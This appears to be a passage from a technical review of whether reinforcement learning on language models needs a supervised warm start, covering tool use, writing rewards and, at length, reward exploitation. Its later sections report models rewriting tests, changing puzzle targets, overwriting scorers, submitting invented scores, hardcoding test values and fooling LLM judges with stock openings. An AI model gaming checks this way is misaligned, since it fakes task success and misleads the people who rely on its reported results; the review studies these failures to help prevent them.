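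Most of these systems were trained on fairly easy questions. Search-R1 used Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and Li and colleagues class HotpotQA among the tasks that need several searches but follow a clear path. ASearcher's training software can handle very long searches, but o3 needed at most one tool call for half of the ASearcher questions that the InfoAgent team sampled. Direct RL has done well on questions where one or two searches are often enough, which is little evidence that it would do well on questions that need 20.

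In *One Tool Is Enough*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that direct RL worked slightly better than a warm start on a less familiar task. Their system, RepoNavigator, reads a bug report and finds the functions that need to change. Its only tool looks up where a name in the code is defined. The score is the number of functions that appear in both the model's answer and the real fix, divided by the number that appear in either.

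| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.46 |
| SFT only | 24.01 |
| SFT, then RL | 25.75 |
| Direct RL | 26.43 |

They conclude that SFT limits what RL can achieve by keeping the model close to recorded attempts. A gap of 0.68 points is too small to establish that, but the result does show that this model did not need a warm start. In a related comparison, they fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts. If the demonstrations here came from the same source, the model had little new to learn from them.

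The researchers had also removed most of the usual obstacles, including the two that a warm start would normally help with, incorrect syntax and rare success. They began with an instruction-tuned model, although they describe it as "pretrained". The software forced every tool call into the correct format, and the prompt named a function to start from. Before training, they dropped every problem that the model failed in all 16 attempts. Half of the reward depended on the share of tool calls that worked, and the other half gave partial credit for an incomplete list of functions.

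Direct RL did much worse with a more complicated set of tools. When rewarded only for its answer, the model scored 24.28 with the single tool and 13.71 with three common search tools added, which is lower than the untrained model scored with one tool. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for simpler tools. This setup would also have been a good place to test a warm start, since demonstrations could have shown the model which tool to use when.

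In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that direct RL also worked on much longer tasks, including office work, data analysis and programming. They trained models through two complete agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, which supply the instructions and tools, manage the context and retry failed calls. Under Claude Code, direct RL raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on their benchmark from 37.06 to 51.87 and an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.54 to 42.05. Song and colleagues conclude that effective training doesn't require a warm start.

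Under OpenClaw, direct RL improved the model, but the warm-started run began with a higher reward, which rose more smoothly, and did better on the benchmark throughout. Without the warm start, entropy fluctuated more and fell sharply late in training, but the run didn't fail. The model had scored 45.11 before any training, so it already had plenty of partly successful attempts to learn from.

Part of that success may come from careful engineering. An agent program can reformat a tool call before showing it to the model again, so the text may no longer match the tokens the model wrote. Song and colleagues trained on the original tokens, used capped importance weights to correct for the mismatch between engines, and discarded rollouts that failed because of infrastructure problems. A team that skipped these steps could easily blame the lack of a warm start for a collapse caused by its software.

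### What predicts the need for a warm start

These studies use different tests and rewards, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable. The pattern of results is still informative.

| System | Starting model | Length of task | Tools | Success before training | Effect of a warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTER | Post-trained reasoner | Up to 50 calls | Python | High without the tool | Large with long examples, none with short ones |
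| InfoAgent | Post-trained | About 20 calls | Web search | Very low on the hardest test | Large on the hardest test, small on the easiest |
| ImagineAgent | Post-trained | One round of tool use | Image tools | Low, with partial credit | Large |
| RepoNavigator | Instruction-tuned | Up to 12 calls | One new tool, format enforced | Low, with partial credit | None |
| ClawGym II | Probably post-trained | Long | OpenClaw's tools | Moderate | Helpful but not essential |

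The starting model is a poor predictor of whether RL can teach tool use without a warm start. In Search-R1, a true base model learned to use its tool, while the strong reasoning model in ASTER stopped using its tool. The number of turns doesn't predict much by itself either. ImagineAgent's model needed only one round of tool use and still benefited from demonstrations, while direct RL worked on the long tasks in *ClawGym II*.

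Familiarity with the tool seems to matter more for how well a skill transfers than for whether RL can begin. Song and colleagues trained one model with a set of basic tools. It gained 18 points with those tools, but under OpenClaw it scored only five points above the untrained model. RepoNavigator's model learned an unfamiliar tool without demonstrations, while ASTER's model stopped making serious use of Python, even though it had almost certainly seen a lot of Python in pretraining.

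Reward sparsity is the best predictor of the four. It explains the results of WebSailor, Search-R1's success on easier questions, and the results of RepoNavigator, where the researchers made the reward unusually dense. It also fits the three InfoAgent tests, but only loosely, because all three scores come from the same training runs and the tests differ in more than difficulty.

But sparse rewards can't explain the loss of tool use in *ASTER*. Its model could already solve many of the problems, so it had plenty of successes, and it learned from them to avoid the tool. ImagineAgent's model could also earn a reward without its tools. For tasks like these, a developer should compare how often the model succeeds with and without the tool. If it does better without the tool, RL will probably reduce tool use even when rewards are plentiful, and demonstrations will have to show sustained tool use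 to reverse that. To test this explanation, one could train ASTER's original model by direct RL on problems it can rarely solve in text but can sometimes solve with Python. If the explanation is right, the model should keep using the tool.

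## Writing, summaries and other generation without an exact checker

A program can check whether the answer to a math problem is 29, but not whether a summary is good, so developers have to reward a proxy for quality. Some compare the model's text with a reference text. Others train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer.

Almost any fluent text gets some reward on these measures, so the model rarely lacks a signal, but bad text can score well. ROUGE-2, a common measure for summaries, is the share of neighboring word pairs in the reference that also appear in the model's text. Suppose the reference headline is "Police close north bridge after crash", which has five pairs. "Police close north bridge after party" is false but scores 80% because it contains four of them. "Crash closes bridge in the north" is true but scores zero because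 it contains none of them.

GRPO can amplify small errors in such a measure because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four summaries score 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. Scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1 would give the same advantages, so the model learns as much from a difference of 0.01, which may be noise, as from the difference between failure and success.

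### Early work, 2015 to 2018

The first researchers to train text generators this way had a harder problem, because their models had no pretraining. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small networks to write headlines, translate German and caption photos. They rewarded headlines with ROUGE-2, and translations and captions with BLEU, which measures how much of the model's text appears in the reference and penalizes short outputs. When they started RL from random weights, it never converged in a reasonable time, so they reported no scores for it.

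A network with random weights chooses among about 10,000 words at each step, which gives about 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word headlines. After supervised training, a good model chose among only about 50 likely words at each step, which leaves about 10¹⁷ headlines, most of them far more sensible.

Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on the reference texts. They then applied RL to only the last two or three words of each text and extended it backward in stages until it covered the whole text. Compared with supervised training alone, this raised the headline score from 13.01 to 16.22, the translation score from 17.74 to 20.73 and the caption score from 27.8 to 29.16.

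Their supervised stage taught the network to write at all, which pretraining does now. The failure of reinforcement learning from random weights is therefore weak evidence that a modern base model needs demonstrations. Their comparison of rewards is more relevant today. The headline model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the supervised model's 8.16, while a model trained on BLEU scored 9.32. This may be because BLEU penalizes extra words and ROUGE-2 doesn't.

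The survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, 2018) reports that RL on ROUGE produced summaries that scored higher than those of supervised models but were hard to read. Combining the RL and supervised losses made the summaries more readable and still beat supervised training on ROUGE. With the combined loss, the reference texts constrained the model throughout RL, which a warm start can't do once it is over.

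### Four recent comparisons

Four more recent studies tested the effect of removing the supervised stage. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a model to label memes as hateful or propagandistic and explain why. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, trained one to caption photos, answer geometry questions and write chest X-ray reports. Zhao, Xu and Li (2025), in *Reason-to-Recommend*, trained one to recommend films and other products. Zhang and colleagues, in *RULE*, trained one to refuse questions about a particular person.

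Macro-F1 in the table below is an average over categories that counts rare and common ones equally. CIDEr measures how closely a text matches references, with more weight on distinctive phrases. The refusal score measures how much the model still reveals, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | Untrained | Direct RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English memes | Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78–0.80 |
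| Arabic memes | Macro-F1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Photo captions | CIDEr | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Geometry answers | CIDEr | 0.27 | 0.35 | 2.29 |
| Chest X-ray reports | CIDEr | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |
| Film recommendations | First choice correct | 18.6% | 15.6% | 40.4% |
| Refusal | Information revealed | 76.9 | 71.4 | 27.7 |

The warm start helped on every task, but none of these studies clearly used a true base model. The meme, refusal and recommendation models had already been through post-training. Yan and colleagues call their Qwen2.5-VL-7B "pre-trained", but it already passed 62% of the prompts on an instruction-following test, so it had almost certainly been trained to follow instructions. None of the tasks involved stories or essays.

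### Good explanations, missing categories

The most surprising failure was the Arabic meme run, where macro-F1 without the warm start was slightly higher than before training. Accuracy was 70.9%, close to the 72.4% to 72.9% of the warm-started models. Kmainasi and colleagues nevertheless say that performance "collapses" without the warm start.

The likely reason is that some categories are rare. About 66% of the test memes are "not propaganda" and 24% are "propaganda", while "not a meme" and "other" make up about 5% each. A model with an F1 score of 0.82 on the largest category, 0.50 on the next and zero on the other two would have a macro-F1 of 0.33. A reward for correct labels does little to discourage a model from ignoring the two rare categories, because doing so makes at most 10% of its answers wrong.

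The model did much better on the explanations, the part of the task with no exact checker. The reward included METEOR, a measure of word overlap with a reference explanation. Direct RL raised METEOR from 0.17 to 0.42 on the Arabic memes, compared with about 0.44 after a warm start. BERTScore, a measure of similarity that wasn't part of the reward, rose from 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.74. So the model learned to write similar explanations almost as well without demonstrations. (GPT-4o wrote the references and people checked them, so these scores show how closely the model matched GPT-4o, which isn't quite the same as quality.)

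The content of the demonstrations made little difference after RL. After SFT alone, the model trained on demonstrations with a label and explanation had a macro-F1 of 0.43 on the Arabic memes. The score was 0.51 when the demonstrations also named the propaganda techniques, and 0.54 when they included step-by-step reasoning as well. After RL, the three models scored 0.58, 0.56 and 0.58.

### When a threshold removes the signal

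Yan and colleagues scored each caption or report against a reference, weighting similarity in meaning at 60%, factual consistency at 28% and overlap in the things named at 12%. The reward was +1 for scores above a threshold and −1 for scores below it. Thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8 worked best.

If eight X-ray reports score between 0.40 and 0.55, every one gets −1, so the group provides no training signal. Yan and colleagues attribute the failure of direct RL to the model's lack of medical knowledge, which kept it from writing reports good enough to earn a reward. They are probably right, but the reward threshold made the problem worse. Using the raw score as the reward would have favored the best of the eight reports, though it would also have made the reward noisier.

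A small warm start was enough for the X-ray reports. SFT on a tenth of the training set, about 540 reports, followed by RL gave a CIDEr of 0.082, compared with 0.090 after a full pass. The photo captions needed a larger one, since CIDEr was 0.68 with the small warm start and 0.99 after a full pass.

RL added little after a full warm start. SFT alone scored 1.02 on photo captions, 2.31 on geometry and 0.090 on X-ray reports, matching or slightly exceeding SFT followed by RL. This isn't surprising, since the scores measure similarity to references and SFT trains the model to reproduce them. The vision model could presumably already recognize the objects in everyday photos, so for captions it may mainly have needed to learn the references' style.

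The warm start also made the model worse at following instructions. After a full pass over the photo captions and then RL, its success rate on the instruction-following prompts fell from 62% to 30%. With a tenth of a pass, the rate fell to 53%, while with direct RL it was 63%.

The team's own method largely avoided this drawback. Like Beliaev's method for math problems, it uses prefixes of the reference answer, which shrink to nothing over the first sixteenth of training. It also gives more weight to hard examples. It scored 0.98 on photo captions and still passed 65% of the instruction prompts, which is further evidence for the success-rate view. The method still needs reference answers, but it doesn't need a separate SFT stage.

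### Half marks for a random ranking

Recommendation tasks have a definite answer, which is the item the user went on to like. Zhao and colleagues had the model rank 20 items, consisting of that one and 19 random ones. But the answer is a weak guide to good recommendations, because the user might have liked some of the other items too.

Their reward has a maximum of 3. The model gets one point for writing at least four reasoning steps, whatever they say, and up to two for ranking the right item highly. First place earns the full two points, second or third place 1.4, fourth or fifth place 1.0, and sixth to tenth place 0.4. A random ranking therefore earns an average of

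(2 + 2 × 1.4 + 2 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.4) / 20 = 0.44

A model that writes four steps of any kind and then ranks at random gets 1.44, almost half the maximum.

Direct RL seems to have left the model worse than it started. After training, it put the right film first for 15.6% of users, the right book for 24.8% and the right electronics product for 11.2%. The untrained model's scores were probably 18.6%, 27.8% and 17.2%. Zhao and colleagues don't label them as such, but the figures match the average gain of 131.81% over the original model that they report. With 1,000 users per test, the gap for electronics is too large to be due to chance, but the gaps for films and books might be due to chance.

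The reward was lower and less stable during direct RL than after a warm start. But the RL stage made only one pass over 500 examples, while the warm start made ten passes over 500, so the warm-started model had far more training. The experiment shows that 500 examples of RL weren't enough for this model, but a longer run might have recovered.

### A model that won't start refusing

In the *RULE* experiments, the model had to refuse questions about one person, such as Stephen King, while still answering questions about similar people, such as J.K. Rowling. For a question about King, the response earned 0.5 for matching a list of refusal phrases and another 0.5 for mentioning King, which was meant to make the model say what it was refusing to discuss.

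An ordinary answer such as "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" gets a reward of 0.5 under this scheme. If every rollout in a group answers the question and names King, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from the group. If some rollouts leave out his name, the update makes the model more likely to mention him but no more likely to refuse. The model can learn to refuse only from rollouts that refuse, and Zhang and colleagues say that models like this one rarely refuse such questions unprompted.

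The results fit this explanation. The table shows how much the model still revealed about the person and how well it answered questions about others.

| Training | Information revealed (lower is better) | Other questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| SFT only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| Direct RL | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| Direct RL with a system prompt | 44.2 | 65.5 |
| SFT, then RL | 27.7 | 73.7 |

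Direct RL left the model almost unchanged. Adding a refusal instruction during rollout generation achieved about two thirds of the reduction from SFT followed by RL, without any demonstrations. This suggests that a shortage of refusals was much of the problem. But with the instruction, the model also did worse on questions about other people, so it hadn't learned where to stop refusing.

Zhang and colleagues think the instruction worked less well than SFT because they removed it when updating the model. The model then had to learn to refuse without the text that had caused the refusals. The main RL stage lasted only 20 steps, so a longer direct run might have produced enough refusals by chance.

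The list of refusal phrases is a rough measure. One pattern matches any response with "not" anywhere before "information", so it would count some ordinary answers as refusals. Zhang and colleagues report that the list agreed with human labels in over 95% of the cases they sampled during training. That is good enough to start with, but a model trained for much longer could learn to exploit the cases where the list is wrong.

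### Why DeepSeek kept RL on writing short

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a different reason for using demonstrations in writing: a reliable reward is hard to build. The alternative was to have another model score the writing, a method DeepSeek had avoided for reasoning because the model being trained could exploit the reward. For tasks like writing, DeepSeek therefore used human annotation to create demonstrations and ran only hundreds of steps of RL. This meant the model had to learn mostly from the demonstrations, even if RL could have started without them.

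DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, compared each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled to avoid favoring one position. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and made sure the preferred responses weren't generally longer than the rejected ones. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of RL.

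In one DeepSeek run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's score on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. This is clear evidence of reward exploitation, but the measured harm was to programming, and DeepSeek doesn't show whether the model's writing got better or worse.

DeepSeek also tested each stage of R1 on open-ended requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Unlike the four comparisons above, these results involve a true base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

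| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (direct RL on reasoning) | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 (warm start) | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 (Dev1 after RL on reasoning) | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 (SFT on 800,000 examples) | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Finished R1 (Dev3 after the final RL) | 87.6 | 92.3 |

A few thousand demonstrations were enough for Dev1 to score far above R1-Zero on both tests. But R1-Zero was trained only on tasks with checkable answers, so its low scores don't show that direct RL with a reward for helpfulness would fail.

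After that, the largest gain came from the final stage of RL, which added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. Earlier RL on reasoning had made little difference to these scores, so most of the gain probably came from the 400 steps that included the helpfulness reward. Even a short run of RL can therefore be very effective on open-ended tasks once a model has a good starting point.

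Some of that gain may come from learning what AI judges rate highly. DeepSeek-V3 used Arena-Hard's prompt format to compare the pairs of responses for the reward model, so the reward was similar to one of the tests, and a model judged both. Ratings by people who had no part in building the reward would show how much of the improvement was real.

The most useful missing experiment is to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, or another true base model, directly on the helpfulness reward. A base model would probably get some reward from the start, because it can already write fluently. It is unclear whether it would learn to write helpful answers before it learned to exploit the reward model, and a run of 400 steps might be too short to find out.

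## Whether a warm start prevents reward exploitation or teaches it

When a model can earn the same reward honestly or by an exploit, RL tends to favor whichever the model already did more often. For example, one failed seed in Bansal and colleagues' direct runs earned only the format reward, which is much easier to get than a correct answer. A warm start on honest demonstrations makes honest solutions more common before RL begins, so it should protect against exploitation. But demonstrations can also contain exploits, or teach habits that a weak checker rewards, and RL will amplify those just as readily.

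### Starting odds

Many recipes penalize the model for moving away from a reference model. For one prompt, let q be a response's probability under the reference model and p its probability under the model in training. Training then maximizes

Σ p × reward − β Σ p ln(p/q)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum is where reward − β ln(p/q) has the same value for every response. The best policy therefore gives each response a probability proportional to

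q × exp(reward/β)

If an honest solution and an exploit earn the same reward, the exponential multiplies both by the same number, and the ratio between them stays as it was in the reference model. Suppose a base model solves a problem honestly in 0.1% of its responses and uses an exploit in 5%. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The exploit starts out 50 times as likely as the honest solution and is still 50 times as likely at the optimum. If a warm start changes the probabilities to 20% and 1%, the honest solution is 20 times as likely, both before and after RL. With β = 0.2, the full results are:

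| Reference model | Honest, before | Exploit, before | Honest, at optimum | Exploit, at optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 5% | 1.7% | 87% |
| Warm-started model | 20% | 1% | 93% | 4.6% |

The average reward would be 0.89 in one run and 0.98 in the other, so the reward curves would look similar. The example also assumes that the reference is a copy of the warm-started model. If developers kept the original base model as the reference, the odds at the optimum would still be 50 to 1 in favor of the exploit, and the warm start would change only where training begins.

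With no penalty, any mixture of the honest solution and the exploit is optimal as long as every response earns the reward, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. In the simplest mathematical model of RL, each response has its own adjustable score, which rises in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. The honest solution and the exploit have the same advantage, so the more common one's score rises faster, and its lead grows until nearly every rollout earns the reward and learning stops.

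Which behavior RL reinforces first also depends partly on chance in sampling. In a group of eight rollouts, the base model has a 34% chance of producing at least one exploit and less than a 1% chance of producing an honest solution. After the warm start, the chance of an exploit falls to 8% and the chance of an honest solution rises to 83%, so RL will probably reinforce many honest solutions before the model samples an exploit.

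*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes an experiment that supports this account. Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in the checker for a set of arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When it accepted any response opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger earned.

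### Exploitation without enough demonstrations

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found reward exploitation in runs with little or no SFT. Their main task is a card game in which the model must make 24 using each of four numbers once. For 5, 4, 10 and 7, one solution is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. They trained LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B, which they describe as base models, and began RL from many points in SFT.

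When RL began from scratch or from an early SFT checkpoint, the reward rose but the success rate stayed flat or low. Jin and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they don't explain what the model did to raise its reward. It may have collected partial credit. Their checker tests the format, then whether the formula uses the right numbers, then the answer. If a wrong answer in the right format scores higher than one in the wrong format, the model can raise its reward just by fixing its format.

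An early checkpoint would have had many format errors to fix. On a version of the game with different values for the face cards, 80% of the model's attempts had an illegal format at SFT checkpoint 10, when it solved no problems. By checkpoint 30, only 1% did, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. If this explanation is right, the model learned a real but minor part of the task, and the reward for it was too large. That is less serious than tampering with a test, but the reward curve would be just as misleading.

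Jin and colleagues show only one example of this failure and don't report how common it was at each checkpoint. They also found that direct RL hardly converged, because the untrained model's scores were overwhelmingly low and the updates became unstable. Their results therefore show that a warm start can prevent this problem, but not how long the warm start needs to be.

In a separate test, they ran 400 steps of direct RL on Qwen-2.5-7B with mathematics problems. The model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 7.7% to 12.3%, but a mathematics reward doesn't discourage losses in other areas, and its score on a safety test fell from 74.5% to 6.5%. Its score on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, also fell, from 33.9% to 15.2%. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model probably often failed to give an answer the test could read.

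Gupta and Joshi ran experiments in which models could overwrite the program that scored them, and found that models learned to exploit it most readily when they rarely earned reward honestly. Phi-4-mini ended up exploiting the scorer in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. A warm start that makes honest success more common should help in such cases.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models tested in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave them long tasks with files, a command line and opportunities to cheat. R1-Zero used an exploit in 13.9% of its attempts, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model. In one attempt, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file.

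The comparison doesn't isolate the warm start, because the two models' post-training differed in many ways, including how much RL they had. OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model trained with a lot of RL, had a rate of 11.8%, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o, so heavy RL could account for much of the gap between the DeepSeek models. Testing DeepSeek-R1, which had both a warm start and extensive RL on reasoning, would help separate the two explanations.

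### Exploits learned from demonstrations

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how exploits pass from demonstrations into RL. Their model received a Countdown number puzzle as two Python files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and the other with a test that checked the answer. It had to return both files and earned the reward if the test passed. The model could pass by solving the puzzle, but also by changing the target number or rewriting the test to accept any answer. The researchers checked each answer against the original puzzle, but did not use this true score in training.

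OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 demonstrations. Khalifa and colleagues used a common filtering method, keeping only the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, passed only because o4-mini had cheated, usually when it couldn't find a solution. The filter couldn't remove them because it used the same test that o4-mini had cheated on.

The researchers first ran direct RL on eight models, at least six of which had already been post-trained. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test. The researchers then gave the other six a warm start on the demonstrations before RL. Two of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began to exploit the test within 100 steps, and their exploitation rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Their true scores fell as exploits replaced honest solutions that had worked. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hardly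 exploited the test, even after the warm start.

So few bad examples could do this much damage because o4-mini tended to cheat on puzzles it couldn't solve. If a smaller model copied the 1.2% rate exactly, only about 9% of its groups of eight rollouts would contain an exploit. But a smaller model will fail more puzzles, so it has more occasions to cheat. On a puzzle it can't solve, the exploit may be the only success in the group, which gives the exploit the largest possible advantage.

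Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of exploits while keeping the warm start at 2,000 demonstrations. These are the approximate exploitation rates that the three small models reached during RL:

| Model | 5% exploits | 10% or 20% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

A larger share of exploits generally led to earlier exploitation. Llama-3.2-3B reached the same high rate in every case but took longest with the 5% set.

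The result for Qwen2.5-3B also suggests that honest demonstrations can protect against reward exploitation. Without a warm start, the model learned to exploit the test by itself, and its final exploit rate was about 60%. After a warm start in which 95% of the demonstrations were honest, the rate was 19%. The figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that the balance between honest work and exploits matters more than whether the model has seen an exploit.

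The demonstrations may also have influenced which exploit the models used. The warm-started Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, while the 3-billion-parameter model trained by direct RL changed the target. On a puzzle with a target of 57, for example, it reached 175 and then edited the file so that 175 was the target. The two models differ in size as well as training, so this comparison can't show that the demonstrations caused the difference.

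The tendency carried over to other programming tasks. Before training, 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, were exploits. After the warm start and RL on Countdown, 38% were. The model often wrote code that returned the values in the visible tests, an exploit it hadn't practiced on Countdown. Another model identified the exploits, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain.

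### The look of good reasoning

An honest demonstration can still teach a model something that a weak grader overvalues. When a language model is the judge, a short opening that sounds like reasoning can get a wrong response accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock openings of this kind led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong responses about 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o about 15% of the time. In one RL run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

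Other graders score each step of the reasoning. In one reported experiment, 43% of the reward gained through RL disappeared when researchers rephrased the model's responses, so a large part of the gain had come from wording.

None of these experiments varied the demonstrations. But if the damage depends on how often a model uses a trigger at the start, as Egashira and colleagues found, demonstrations full of trigger phrases would probably make the exploit easier to find. A warm start could also make other exploits harder to find. In another experiment in the survey, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty responses that the judge accepted. Demonstrations almost never contain empty responses, so SFT would make the model produce them less often.

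*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) gives an example of SFT teaching a habit that looks rigorous but seems to lower accuracy. In the paper's tests, the base model OLMo2-7B never wrote Python code when solving mathematics problems. After SFT, the model wrote code in 98% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. Its accuracy was 21% with code and 40% without, though the second figure covers only about ten problems.

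RL with a reward for format alone, or for matching a wrong answer, made the SFT version worse. When the researchers also required responses to avoid Python, the same two rewards raised its accuracy by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. RL that rewarded correct answers reduced the use of code without this rule, so an accurate reward could undo a bad habit from the demonstrations, while the poor rewards needed the rule.

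### Random rewards

The main experiment in *Spurious Rewards* shows what RL amplifies when the reward carries no useful information. Shao and colleagues used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems before RL.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
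| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A reward for any boxed answer is very easy to exploit. The Llama model that opened with an answer box and then repeated itself would have received the full reward. Qwen still improved with this reward, while Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained little or got worse with random or incorrect rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to habits from pretraining. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its responses, even though it couldn't run the code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of responses containing code to about 90% or more. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, while doing the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct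 lowered accuracy by 21.6 points.

Rewards assigned by coin toss should not push the model in any particular direction, since good and bad responses are rewarded equally often. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping creates a bias. With limits of 20% in each direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore restricts random updates that lower the token's probability but not those that raise it, which strengthens whatever the model already does most. When they removed clipping, the gains were no longer reliable. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* makes this bias its main explanation.

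Other researchers dispute it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias is too small to provide a training signal, and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest from memory for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious rewards bring out memorized answers. On AIME 2025, which appeared after Qwen's training, the uninformative rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. So contamination probably explains a good part of the gain on MATH-500.

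All of these explanations depend on what the model could do before RL. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this more directly by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. One checkpoint changed more than the other, so the effect of training depended on the starting model.

A warm start seems to remove most of the effect. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more accurate but its instruction-tuned version only slightly more accurate. Some of the base model's gain may have come from adapting to the test's prompt format, which the tuned version could already handle. This is a problem for any comparison of direct RL with a warm start, because the direct run can gain many points without learning anything from its reward. A control run with random rewards, like the one for Olmo 3, measures the size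 of that gain.

### What a warm start can't make up for

In the worked example, the warm start improved the odds of an honest solution from 1:50 to 20:1, a factor of 1,000. At the penalized optimum, rewarding the honest solution more than the exploit by β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β, would have the same effect. That difference is 1.4 when β = 0.2, more than the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1, but only 0.07 when β = 0.01. A warm start can therefore outweigh a seriously flawed reward if the penalty is strong, but a strong penalty also limits what the model can learn. If the penalty is weak and the exploit earns even a slightly higher reward, the exploit will eventually become more common than the honest solution once the model samples it often enough.

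A model also earns nothing for honest attempts at problems it can't solve, while an exploit may work on all of them. In Thaman's tests, all 13 models exploited the reward more often on harder versions of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploitation rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. A warm start that teaches a model to solve easy problems honestly may therefore do little to prevent exploitation when training moves on to hard ones.

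The best result for a warm start comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who removed every exploit from the demonstrations and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same flawed test as the reward. Exploitation stayed near zero throughout RL, and the true score reached about 0.78, the highest of any version. But this model hadn't exploited the test under direct RL either, so the experiment shows that clean demonstrations don't teach exploitation, but not whether they prevent it. The two models that did learn to exploit the test under direct RL would have been a better test of prevention.

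They also tried to stop exploitation during RL, after a warm start on the contaminated demonstrations. Telling the model not to tamper with the test reduced exploitation, but the stricter of two warnings drove the true score to zero. Subtracting 0.25 to 0.75 from the reward for a detected exploit worked better, and the true score recovered. This requires detecting exploits, which was easy here because a program could check whether the model had edited the files. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an approach that doesn't require detection. In its coding experiments, exploitation reached 49.8% under ordinary RL, and adding a penalty during training lowered it while keeping the gain in accuracy. The paper attributes this to the model sampling fewer exploits for RL to reinforce, which is also how a good warm start should work.

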